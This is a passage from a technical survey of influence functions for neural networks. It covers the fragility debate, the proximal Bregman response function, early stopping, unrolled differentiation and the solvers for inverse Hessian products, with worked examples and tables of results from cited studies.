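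In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) analysed the mismatch between the influence formula and the true effect of removing a training example in very wide two-layer networks. They trained only the first layer, using squared loss and a penalty on distance from the initial parameters. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. They proved that the formula contains the example's residual in the full fit, while the true effect contains its residual after removal. With a weak penalty, the network fits the example almost perfectly, so the first residual is close to zero even if the second is large.

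Adding the penalty (c/2)‖θ‖² to the example with two demands shows how much the penalty's strength, c, matters. Removing the second training example takes θ₂ to zero for every c > 0.

| Penalty strength c | θ₂ after training | Estimated change if removed | True change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.990 | −0.0098 | −0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.25 | −0.500 |

Zhang and Zhang also calculated the effect of removal directly from the linear approximation, without using the slope at θ̂. For the 40 most influential images in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.97 with the results of retraining in networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units. The effect of retraining can therefore be predictable even when the usual formula fails, at least for extremely wide networks. Their proof requires a width that grows at least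 as fast as n⁸.

### The case that influence functions are fragile

By 2020, almost the only evidence that the formula could predict retraining in a deep network was Koh and Liang's test on a network of about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi extended the test to larger networks and data sets in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They used warm starts throughout, and reported similar correlations where they compared these with retraining from scratch.

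They began with the Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers from three species, because the networks were small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. With one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The Hessian was singular without weight decay, so they used a damping of 0.001. In a separate comparison, widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Making the network eight layers deep also lowered it considerably.

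They attributed the effect of depth partly to curvature, since the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth. That explanation is incomplete because high curvature by itself makes the minimiser move less. It would harm the estimate mainly if the curvature also changed quickly near θ̂.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss. LeNet is a small, early image network, and the VGG and ResNet networks are much deeper.

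| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five did better without it. Each correlation comes from 40 removals and one test image. With 40 points, a correlation near zero has a sampling error of about 0.16, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

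The correlation also depended on the choice of images. For the small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was much lower for training images with modest estimated influence than for those with the highest. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, both correlations were below 0.15 for each of two test images.

### The reply and the later evidence

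Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the tests might be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initial parameters. The largest eigenvalue grew with the size of the network, as Basu and colleagues had found, but they found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation.

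This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions from a few training runs, but the experiment differs from the one it repeats. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer after each removal, and calculated influence for that layer alone. With the lower layers fixed, the problem is close to logistic regression, and the flat directions of the lower layers have no effect. A deeper network could therefore pass this test even if the formula failed for the network as a whole.

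They also criticised Spearman's correlation, showing two sets of estimates that both scored about 0.85 although only one was close to the true changes in loss. The measure can therefore overrate poor estimates, but this flaw can't explain why the correlations for large networks were so low. Their own results for larger networks agreed with the earlier ones. Of the networks they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation.

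Bae and colleagues (2022) had already found that influence estimates agreed poorly with retraining for 20 training images chosen at random instead of the most influential ones. Across five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the Spearman correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 for cold starts and from −0.51 to 0.58 for warm starts, so a warm start alone does not make the formula reliable. The networks had not fully converged, and the estimates agreed much better with a substitute objective that accounts for this.

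The benefit of weight decay has the most support. Bae and colleagues found that increasing it reduced every part of the discrepancy they measured, and in the reply, regularisation improved the estimates on Iris. Zhang and Zhang explain why a weak penalty causes problems. The CIFAR-10 figures show that the benefit is not universal.

The claim about depth has weaker support, since Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the discrepancy. In their experiments, the error from the linear approximation even fell as networks became wider, because wide networks behave more like linear models.

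Part of the disagreement may come from noise in retraining. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more passes over the full data set, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 even though no example had been removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Deleting one example from a large data set changes the distribution of possible trained models very slightly, while two runs on identical data can differ much more. A low correlation with single runs may therefore be weak evidence against the formula. Averaging many runs with and without the example gives a fairer comparison, and *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) does a version of this by averaging over random continuations of training from the final model.

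## A network stopped before its gradient is zero

Many neural networks never reach a minimum because practitioners stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the training objective R is then usually small but not zero, so it does not cancel in the derivation of the influence formula.

Even a small leftover gradient can outweigh the effect of one example. Removing one of 55,000 training images changes the gradient of R by 1/55,000 of that image's gradient. If the leftover gradient is a thousandth the length of the image's gradient, it is 55 times as large as that change.

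### A constant shift plus the influence

Koh and Liang examine this case in an appendix. Call the stopping point θₛ and the leftover gradient g = ∇R(θₛ). Adding εL(z, θ) to the objective changes the gradient at θₛ from g to g + ε∇L(z, θₛ), and the Hessian from H to H + ε∇²L(z, θₛ). A Newton step from θₛ is therefore

−[H + ε∇²L(z, θₛ)]⁻¹[g + ε∇L(z, θₛ)].

Koh and Liang drop the terms that contain ε² or the product of ε and g, which leaves

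−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ).

The term −H⁻¹g is the Newton step for further training on the full data and is the same for every example. The remaining term is ε times the usual influence, computed at θₛ instead of θ̂. The formula therefore no longer estimates the parameters that retraining would reach, but it can still help compare examples.

Full training on the three-point data from least squares, (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), ends at θ̂ = 2.5, but suppose it stops at θ = 2. The gradient 2θ − 5 is then −1 and the Hessian is 2, so the constant shift is +0.5, which would complete the training. The gradient of (2, 6) at θ = 2 is −4, so the estimated change from removing that point is −0.667. Retraining without it moves θ from 2 to 1.5, an actual change of −0.5.

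When the change in weight is small, the constant shift accounts for most of the change in θ. If we lower the weight of (2, 6) by 0.01 and then train to the end, θ rises from 2 to 2.49, whereas the influence estimate is a fall of 0.02. Almost all of the actual change comes from completing the training.

The influences of the training examples add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss. If training stops before the gradient is zero, the estimated changes from removing each example in turn add up to H⁻¹g, which is −0.5 here.

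### The term that depends on both

Dropping the product of ε and g is safe only if g is small. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) keeps this product. Write Δ₀ for −H⁻¹g, the move from further training on the full data. In the upweighting convention and without damping, the part of the Newton step that depends on the example is then

−εH⁻¹[∇L(z, θₛ) + ∇²L(z, θₛ)Δ₀].

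The bracket is a first-order approximation of the example's gradient at θₛ + Δ₀, the point that further training would reach. The approximation is exact in least squares, so the extra term turns the influence at the stopping point into the influence at the minimum. The table compares both estimates with the actual difference between training to the end with each example and without it.

| Example removed | Estimate at θ = 2 | Estimate with the additional term | Actual difference |
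|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.17 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| (2, 6) | −0.67 | −0.33 | −1 |

The model at θ = 2 fits (1, 2) exactly, so the usual formula gives that example zero influence, even though removing it would change the result of further training. The additional term corrects this. It makes the estimate for (2, 6) worse, but only because stopping early had partly offset the underestimate caused by that example's high leverage.

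The same paper leaves the term out of its experiments to stay consistent with earlier methods. Using it requires an estimate of Δ₀, and the paper suggests it as a starting point for better methods.

### The first test on a network that had not converged

Koh and Liang ran their test on the 2,616-parameter convolutional network for handwritten digits described earlier. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Another 500,000 steps, each using all the training data, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of λ = 0.01.

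"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compares estimated influences on a test image's loss with the actual changes in that loss after retraining. The comparison covers the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed one at a time. The Pearson correlation was 0.86. Each retraining started from the already trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps.

This design suits the formula in two ways. A warm start keeps the retrained network near the point where the formula takes its derivatives. Because all 100 runs start from the same parameters, further training also shifts the test loss by a similar amount in each. Adding the same number to every result leaves a correlation unchanged, so 0.86 is evidence about how the examples differ in their effect on the test loss, but it doesn't show that the formula predicted the change in loss itself.

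### An objective whose minimum is the stopping point

Bae and colleagues keep the parameters θₛ and replace the training objective with one that has its minimum at θₛ. The loss of example i is ℓ(fᵢ(θ), yᵢ), where fᵢ(θ) is the network's output and yᵢ is the label. They assume that ℓ is convex in the output, which is true of squared error and the usual classification loss. R is still not convex in the parameters.

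The replacement uses a Bregman divergence, which is the height of a convex function above one of its tangents. For example i it is

Dᵢ(θ) = ℓ(fᵢ(θ), yᵢ) − ℓ(fᵢ(θₛ), yᵢ) − ∇ℓ(fᵢ(θₛ), yᵢ)ᵀ[fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θₛ)],

where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the output. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so Dᵢ is never negative, and it is zero when the output is the same as at θₛ.

For the squared error ½(f − y)², the divergence simplifies to ½[fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θₛ)]², in which the current prediction replaces the label. Bae and colleagues note that the same is true for the classification loss, up to a constant. If the network gives an image a 70% probability of being a 7, ordinary training pushes that probability towards 100%, while the divergence is lowest if it stays at 70%.

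The substitute objective averages these divergences and adds the penalty on movement that corresponds to damping:

B(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the minimiser of B(θ) + εL(z, θ), written as a function of ε.

### Deriving the influence for the substitute objective

The first step is to check that the gradient of B is zero at θₛ. Let Jᵢ(θ) be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs for example i with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule,

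∇B(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(θ)ᵀ[∇ℓ(fᵢ(θ), yᵢ) − ∇ℓ(fᵢ(θₛ), yᵢ)] + λ(θ − θₛ).

At θ = θₛ, each bracket and the last term are zero, so the zero-gradient condition holds exactly, no matter how early training stopped. The point θₛ is also the only global minimiser of B, because every part of B is zero there and the penalty is positive everywhere else.

The next step is the Hessian of B. Each term in the sum is a product of Jᵢ(θ)ᵀ and a bracket, so the product rule gives two parts. Differentiating the bracket gives

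Jᵢ(θ)ᵀ ∇²ℓ(fᵢ(θ), yᵢ) Jᵢ(θ),

where ∇²ℓ is the curvature of the loss in the outputs. Differentiating the Jacobian gives the second derivatives of the network's outputs, each multiplied by an entry of the bracket. At θₛ the bracket is zero, so this second part vanishes. With the penalty's contribution, the Hessian of B at θₛ is exactly G + λI, where

G = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ ∇²ℓᵢ Jᵢ, with every factor computed at θₛ.

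When the loss is convex in the outputs, the Gauss–Newton matrix G has no negative eigenvalues, because vᵀGv is an average of terms (Jᵢv)ᵀ∇²ℓᵢ(Jᵢv) and convexity makes each term nonnegative. So G + λI is invertible for every λ > 0.

The usual argument with two conditions now applies. Let θ(ε) be the PBRF. The gradient is zero at both minimisers:

∇B(θₛ) = 0

∇B(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating the second condition with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives

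(G + λI) × dθ(ε)/dε + ∇L(z, θₛ) = 0,

so the influence on the parameters is −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ).

Bae and colleagues derive the Hessian only for linear models, where G and H coincide. For networks, they replace the outputs with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one before solving for the minimum. The calculation above shows that the derivative at ε = 0 needs neither approximation. The approximations matter only when ε is not infinitesimal.

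### How the Gauss–Newton matrix differs from the Hessian

The Hessian of the original objective R is G plus a term that multiplies the second derivatives of the outputs by the slopes of the loss. When a network fits the data poorly, those slopes are large and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues.

For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs θ₁θ₂x, and training on the single example x = 1, y = 4 with squared error has stopped at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. The output is 1 and the error is −3. All four entries of G are 1, whereas H has 1 on its diagonal and −2 off it. Along the direction (1, 1), which increases both weights equally, G has a curvature of 2 and H has a curvature of −1.

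An example with the gradient (−1, −1) has a loss that falls as both weights grow. If we add it, the formula with H gives an influence of (−1, −1), which predicts that both weights shrink. With G and a small λ, the influence is about (½, ½), so both weights grow. Damping H also gives the right direction, but only when λ is above 1.

For the three-point data, with the stopping point at θ = 2 and no damping, the PBRF's substitute objective is (θ − 2)². Lowering the weight of (2, 6) by 0.01 moves its minimiser by −0.0204, close to the influence estimate of −0.02. The PBRF therefore leaves out the change of +0.49 that comes from ordinary further training.

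Removing the example completely moves the PBRF by −2, three times the estimate of −0.667. The factor of three is the leverage correction from least squares. However, retraining on the other two examples moves θ by only −0.5, because retraining fits θ to their labels. In the substitute objective, those two examples only keep their predictions close to the values at θ = 2, while the removal pushes the prediction for (2, 6) away from its label.

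### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues used the PBRF to divide the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They then compared a series of networks, each of which changed one thing:

1. A cold start without the example, trained for one and a half times the original number of epochs (passes through the data).
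2. A warm start from θₛ without the example, for half the original number of epochs.
3. The same warm start with the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².
4. A warm start that minimises the PBRF objective.
5. The same objective with linear outputs and a quadratic loss, whose exact minimum is the influence estimate.
6. The influence estimate from LiSSA, the series approximation that avoids inverting the matrix.

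The distances between successive networks are called the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearisation error and the solver error. Bae and colleagues measured each as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. For logistic regression with a penalty, all five rounded to zero. The table gives some of the results for neural networks.

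| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Perceptron, images of clothing | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
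| Transformer, English text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The perceptrons are fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and the autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it. Sizes are comparable only within a row, because the outputs of different networks have different scales. The sum of the five parts is an upper limit on the total difference rather than the difference itself, because one change can partly undo another.

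In every row, the two errors are small compared with the warm-start and non-convergence gaps. This pattern is weakest for the small transformer, a two-layer language model that Bae and colleagues trained for only ten epochs. Its linearisation error is about a sixth of its proximity gap. They also found that the linearisation error rose sharply when they removed larger groups of examples.

Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, as expected. Stronger damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors, because it made the equations easier to solve and kept the parameters near θₛ, but it increased the proximity gap. So a larger λ can bring the estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

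The choice of λ can also distort comparisons between algorithms. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients, another iterative way to apply the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping for the two methods.

### Agreement with retraining and with the PBRF

The estimated changes in test loss were tested on the same networks. The table gives Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and the results of three kinds of retraining on a tenth of MNIST. The last column gives the rank correlation for the PBRF.

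| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The contrast between the PBRF and both kinds of ordinary retraining is too large and too consistent to be chance. The individual retraining figures are much less certain, because with 20 deletions a correlation near zero has a sampling error of about 0.23. An appendix also gives the perceptron's cold-start correlation as −0.10, apparently for the same experiment, so the −0.55 is not good evidence that the estimates were systematically reversed.

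LeNet's correlation of 0.93 may also overstate how accurate the estimates are. The rank correlation is only 0.52, which suggests that a few examples with large effects account for most of the agreement. The estimates may be good enough for finding the single most influential example, but the order of the remaining examples is unreliable.

Bae and colleagues repeated part of the test with the damped Hessian in place of G. Across four data sets, the rank correlation between the estimates and the PBRF was 0.71 to 0.88 with the damped Hessian, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 with G. This fits the derivation, in which G + λI is the exact Hessian of the substitute objective at θₛ.

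Bae and colleagues also removed the effect of further training without using the PBRF. They continued training twice from θₛ, once on the full data and once without the example, and took the difference. The Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.92 on the four data sets, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for an ordinary warm start. Much of the disagreement between the influence estimates and the warm start therefore came from further training.

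This comparison is arguably stronger evidence for the formula than its agreement with the PBRF, because both runs minimise a real training objective. The formula still agreed most closely with the PBRF, with correlations from 0.85 to 0.98.

### A different question, and who wanted it answered

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that they accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. This explains how the formula can be useful even though it predicts retraining badly in their experiments. The PBRF also gives researchers a fixed target for judging algorithms. They can check whether a better solver brings the estimates closer to the PBRF, without training the network to convergence or adding weight decay.

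Some practical tasks need no more than this. Bae and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10% of its images, and ranked all the images by how much removing each one would change the loss on that image. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence estimates did about as well. However, they compared these rankings only with checking images in random order, which is a weak baseline.

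*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, includes a subsection on the PBRF. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) take −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L as the PBRF's exact influence and use it to steer language models, shifting a model's internal activations towards a concept while it generates text. They use the influence scores to give more weight to the example texts that best express the concept.

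Dixon and colleagues report better steering than with existing methods that weight all the texts equally. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but it doesn't test them against the PBRF. The application also doesn't need retraining. Its purpose is to find texts that would strengthen the concept if the model gave them more weight while its other predictions changed as little as possible, and the PBRF fits that purpose well.

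The PBRF is less suited to finding out what would have happened without an example. A hospital that asks whether its model would have treated a child differently without four particular patients in the data is asking about retraining without them. The PBRF keeps predictions on the training data close to those of the existing model, which learned from those four patients. What the network learned from them early in training, including features it now uses for other patients, is part of the starting point and largely stays in place.

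The three gaps matter to such a user in different ways. Bae and colleagues call the effect of extended training "simply a nuisance", and excluding it is reasonable because it would occur even if nobody removed an example. The proximity gap depends on a number the user chose. The warm-start gap is a real difference between continuing to train the network without the example and training without it from the start, and it was the largest of the three in several of their experiments.

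The agreement with the PBRF is also partly guaranteed by construction, because the influence formula is the exact derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0. Their closeness shows that removing one example is a small enough change for the derivative to be accurate, and that the solver works, but it doesn't show whether the PBRF is the right target. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution* makes a similar objection, describing the PBRF objective as non-standard and tailored to be close to influence functions.

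### Further training as the target

That paper proposes a different target for people who have only the finished model, such as one they downloaded. They can't rerun the original training to find out how much an example contributed, but they can measure how sensitive the model is to the example now. They do this by continuing training from θₛ with and without the example, taking the difference in test loss, and averaging it over many random orders of the data.

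This is close to the pair of continued runs in Bae and colleagues' experiment, with two refinements. The averaging removes some of the noise from the order of the training examples. Subtracting the run on the full data also left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch on some data sets, so the paper's main results subtract the average over all the runs that each omit one example.

The paper tested this with small perceptrons on four tables of data, an image network on CIFAR-10, and BERT, an earlier language model, on sentences labelled by sentiment. It used 100 random orders for each data set and measured the effects of removing 50 or 100 training examples. The score was the cosine similarity between the estimated and measured effects, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional.

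One of the simplest methods ignores curvature and uses only the inner product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. When λ is very large, the damped formula is nearly proportional to this inner product, because (G + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ. After a little further training, the inner product was among the best estimates on most data sets, but the similarity fell as training continued.

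The standard influence estimates, which include curvature, kept their accuracy for longer and sometimes improved, but they never reached the simple method's best scores within the amount of training tested. LiSSA was consistently worse with the actual Hessian than with the Gauss–Newton matrix, in line with Bae and colleagues' comparison. Averaging over more random orders raised the similarity for every method, so part of the apparent error in single runs was noise.

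All the similarities were considerably lower for CIFAR-10 and the sentences than for the tables. The close agreement with the PBRF on images therefore does not extend to actual further training, even after averaging and subtracting the common effect. The two studies used different networks and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

The proposed target also requires choosing how long to continue training. If training continues too briefly, the effect of one example may be too small to measure, but if it continues too long, the result may describe a model that has moved well away from the one under study. The paper does not specify the right length, but suggests that the range over which the Taylor approximations remain accurate could serve as a guide.

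## Deriving the same formula from the steps of training

The influence formula compares two minimisers and does not depend on how training reaches them. Unrolled differentiation instead treats the final parameters as the result of a chain of updates, each depending on ε, and differentiates through the chain. If training settles at a minimum with an invertible Hessian, the result approaches −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). The method also gives a derivative for training that stops after a fixed number of steps.

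### Differentiating gradient descent

Gradient descent with step size η on the upweighted objective makes the update

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η[∇R(θ(t)) + ε∇L(z, θ(t))].

The starting point is the same for every ε. Let s(t) be the derivative of θ(t) with respect to ε at ε = 0, so that s(0) = 0. Differentiating both sides gives

s(t+1) = (I − ηH)s(t) − η∇L(z, θ(t)),

where H is the Hessian of R at θ(t). The last term is the push from the extra weight at step t. The matrix I − ηH carries the effect of earlier pushes forward, and with a small η it shrinks that effect wherever R curves upward.

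For a run that starts at θ̂, both H and the gradient g = ∇L(z, θ̂) stay constant, and the pushes form a geometric series:

s(t) = −η[I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)ᵗ⁻¹]g = −[I − (I − ηH)ᵗ]H⁻¹g.

If (I − ηH)ᵗ goes to zero, s(t) approaches −H⁻¹g. Once s stops changing, it satisfies Hs = −g, which is the differentiated zero-gradient condition.

For the example (2, 6) in the three-point data, H = 2 and the gradient is −2. With η = 0.25, each step halves s and adds 0.5, so s takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1, the influence found earlier.

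If training starts at θ = 0 instead, the derivative still converges to the same value. The example's gradient is −12 at first and approaches −2 by the end of training. The derivative is 3, 3.25, 2.75 and 2.19 after the first four steps, and 1.05 after ten. The example has a large effect early on, but later steps undo most of it because the minimiser doesn't depend on the starting point.

### Step size, early stopping and flat directions

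In a direction of curvature h, t steps from θ̂ multiply the gradient by −[1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ]/h. This converges to −1/h only if ηh is between 0 and 2, so η must be below 2 divided by the largest curvature. For the three-point data the limit is η = 1, where s alternates between 2 and 0. At η = 1.25, s takes the values 2.5, −1.25 and 4.375, with swings that keep growing. Ordinary training on R also fails to converge at these step sizes.

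Stopping after t steps has nearly the same effect as damping with λ = 1/(ηt). The table compares the size of the multiplier after 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 with its size in the damped formula at λ = 0.01.

| Curvature h | No damping, 1/h | 1,000 steps | Damping, 1/(h + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63.2 | 50.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95.2 | 90.9 |
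| 0 | undefined | 100 | 100 |

Unlike damping, the limit from early stopping also applies to a retrained model if it trains for the same number of steps.

I − ηH leaves s unchanged in a flat direction. If ∇L has no component in that direction, s keeps its value from earlier training. Otherwise, s grows by the same amount at every step. In the earlier example with a line of minimisers and the gradient (1, 0), s is about (−50.2, 49.8) after 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, and another 1,000 steps roughly double both figures. Negative curvature is worse because the growth compounds. With h = −1 and η = 0.1, s grows by at least 10% a step, which multiplies any existing effect almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

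Unrolling still uses a linear approximation at ε = 0 to predict the effect of removing an example completely. Suppose training starts from (0, 0) with η = 0.25 on the two examples, where the first is fit by θ₁ = 1 and the second by θ₂ = 1. Without the second example, θ₂ stays at zero throughout training.

| Steps | Estimated change in θ₂ if removed | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
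| 8 | −0.39 | −0.66 |
| 30 | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| 100 | −0.00002 | −1.00 |

The estimate is exact after one step and almost zero after 100. Lowering the weight slightly only makes θ₂ approach 1 more slowly, so the effect disappears with enough steps, but a weight of zero keeps θ₂ from approaching 1 at all. The estimate can therefore disagree with a cold start even when it accounts for the whole run.

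### The same series inside the solvers

A program that applies the influence formula must find x = H⁻¹v for some gradient v without forming H. LiSSA starts from x = 0 and repeats

x ← (I − αH)x + αv.

With α = η and v = g, this is the recursion for −s at fixed parameters. So J iterations of LiSSA compute the derivative that J steps of gradient descent from θ̂ would have, which is why stopping LiSSA early adds damping. Each iteration needs one Hessian-vector product, which LiSSA estimates from a few random examples, much as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch.

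LiSSA is also gradient descent on the quadratic ½xᵀHx − vᵀx, whose gradient is Hx − v. Conjugate gradients minimises the same quadratic, but chooses each new direction d so that dᵀHd′ = 0 for every earlier direction d′. It then moves to the lowest point along d, and this step does not undo earlier progress.

Suppose H is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.02, and v = (2, 0.02), so the solution is (1, 1). With α = 0.5, LiSSA gets the first entry right after one iteration but needs 459 to bring the second within 1%, while conjugate gradients needs two steps in total. In general, the number of iterations grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature for LiSSA, and to the square root of that ratio for conjugate gradients. But conjugate gradients needs the same H at every step, so each step usually requires a pass over all the training data.

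Both methods require H to have no negative eigenvalues. If it has one, LiSSA's series diverges and the quadratic has no minimum. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a ResNet for which the lowest eigenvalue of H was about −5. The weight decay of about 0.0001 was too small to offset this, and damping strong enough to make H positive definite would have outweighed most of the other curvature.

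In their experiments, estimates from conjugate gradients had no predictive power, so they switched to the conjugate residual method, which minimises the length of Hx − v and works even when H has negative eigenvalues. A test of influence functions may therefore fail because of the solver.

To score whole training sets, they used the Arnoldi iteration to find the directions where the curvature is largest in absolute value, and inverted H only in those directions. This amounts to holding the parameters fixed in every other direction.

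### Five assumptions and the one that fails

In a real run, the Hessian changes from step to step. Writing H(k) for the Hessian at step k, the derivative after T steps is

s(T) = −Σₜ η [product of (I − ηH(k)) over all later steps k] ∇L(z, θ(t)).

TracIn, a popular method that multiplies training and test gradients at checkpoints saved during training, in effect leaves out the product. For the example (2, 6) trained from θ = 0, adding up the pushes without the product gives 10.0 after ten steps, but the true derivative is 1.05.

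Schioppa and colleagues count this among five problematic assumptions behind influence estimates:

1. The objective must be convex for the retrained parameters to be a function of ε.
2. The Hessian is invertible, and inverting it is numerically stable.
3. The path that training takes does not matter.
4. The effects of separate training steps simply add up.
5. The final parameters change in proportion to ε when ε is small.

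They show that the first is unnecessary if the Hessian is invertible. Their theorem also holds when training stops at a point θₛ where the gradient ∇R(θₛ) is not zero. For each small ε, exactly one point θ near θₛ has ∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) equal to ∇R(θₛ). As ε increases from zero, this point initially moves at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ). In least squares, it is the PBRF without damping. However, the theorem does not guarantee that training would reach this point. If θₛ is near a saddle point, the formula tracks how the saddle shifts, while gradient descent moves away from it.

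The Arnoldi iteration deals with an unstable inverse, and the full sum above deals with the path and with the interaction between steps. That leaves proportionality. Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between a run with the extra term and a run without it by

Cετ(1 + e²ᴬᵗ), with t = τ,

where τ is the sum of the step sizes, C limits the size of the extra push, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. The bound is a worst case. It grows exponentially even for the three-point data, where the actual distance settles down, because A ignores whether the curvature is positive or negative.

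Schioppa and colleagues tested whether real networks come close to this worst case. They took partly trained networks and continued training each one twice, with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, using the same batches in the same order. They used BERT on sentences labelled by sentiment and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In both, the distance between the two runs grew exponentially with τ, quickly at first and then more slowly.

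### How long a prediction stays good

Schioppa and colleagues then tested the estimates themselves. For each of 32 training examples, they lowered the example's weight by 0.01 and continued training from a checkpoint. After each step, they compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores computed at the checkpoint.

For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. It fell more slowly in a version trained with plain SGD. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and took longer to disappear. The language model T5 and a vision transformer showed the same decline, though the vision transformer's peak was much higher than the ResNet's.

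Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited amount of further training, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. The decline is convincing because it appears in four architectures, but it has two possible causes. The tangent may become inaccurate as the runs separate, or the derivative may change during training while the scores stay as they were at the checkpoint. Proportionality fails only in the first case. The weight change of 0.01 was also large, at 500 times the original weight of one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Deleting an image changes its weight much less, so the runs should stay close for longer. If the distance between them grows exponentially, though, a much smaller change extends that time only modestly.

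A few training steps are enough for some uses. To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test case, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. This worked far more often for BERT than using random examples with the same original label, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

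They also collected 14 misclassified comments from a noisy data set on toxic language, each paired with a mislabelled training comment that had a high influence score. Training on the corrected comment fixed the prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs.

### Errors along a recorded run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, come closer to separating the two causes, because they recompute the derivative along the recorded run. They remove an example from a single training step, rather than from the whole data set, and repeat all later steps with the same batches. To first order, adding up the effects of these removals over every step that uses the example gives the effect of lowering its weight throughout training.

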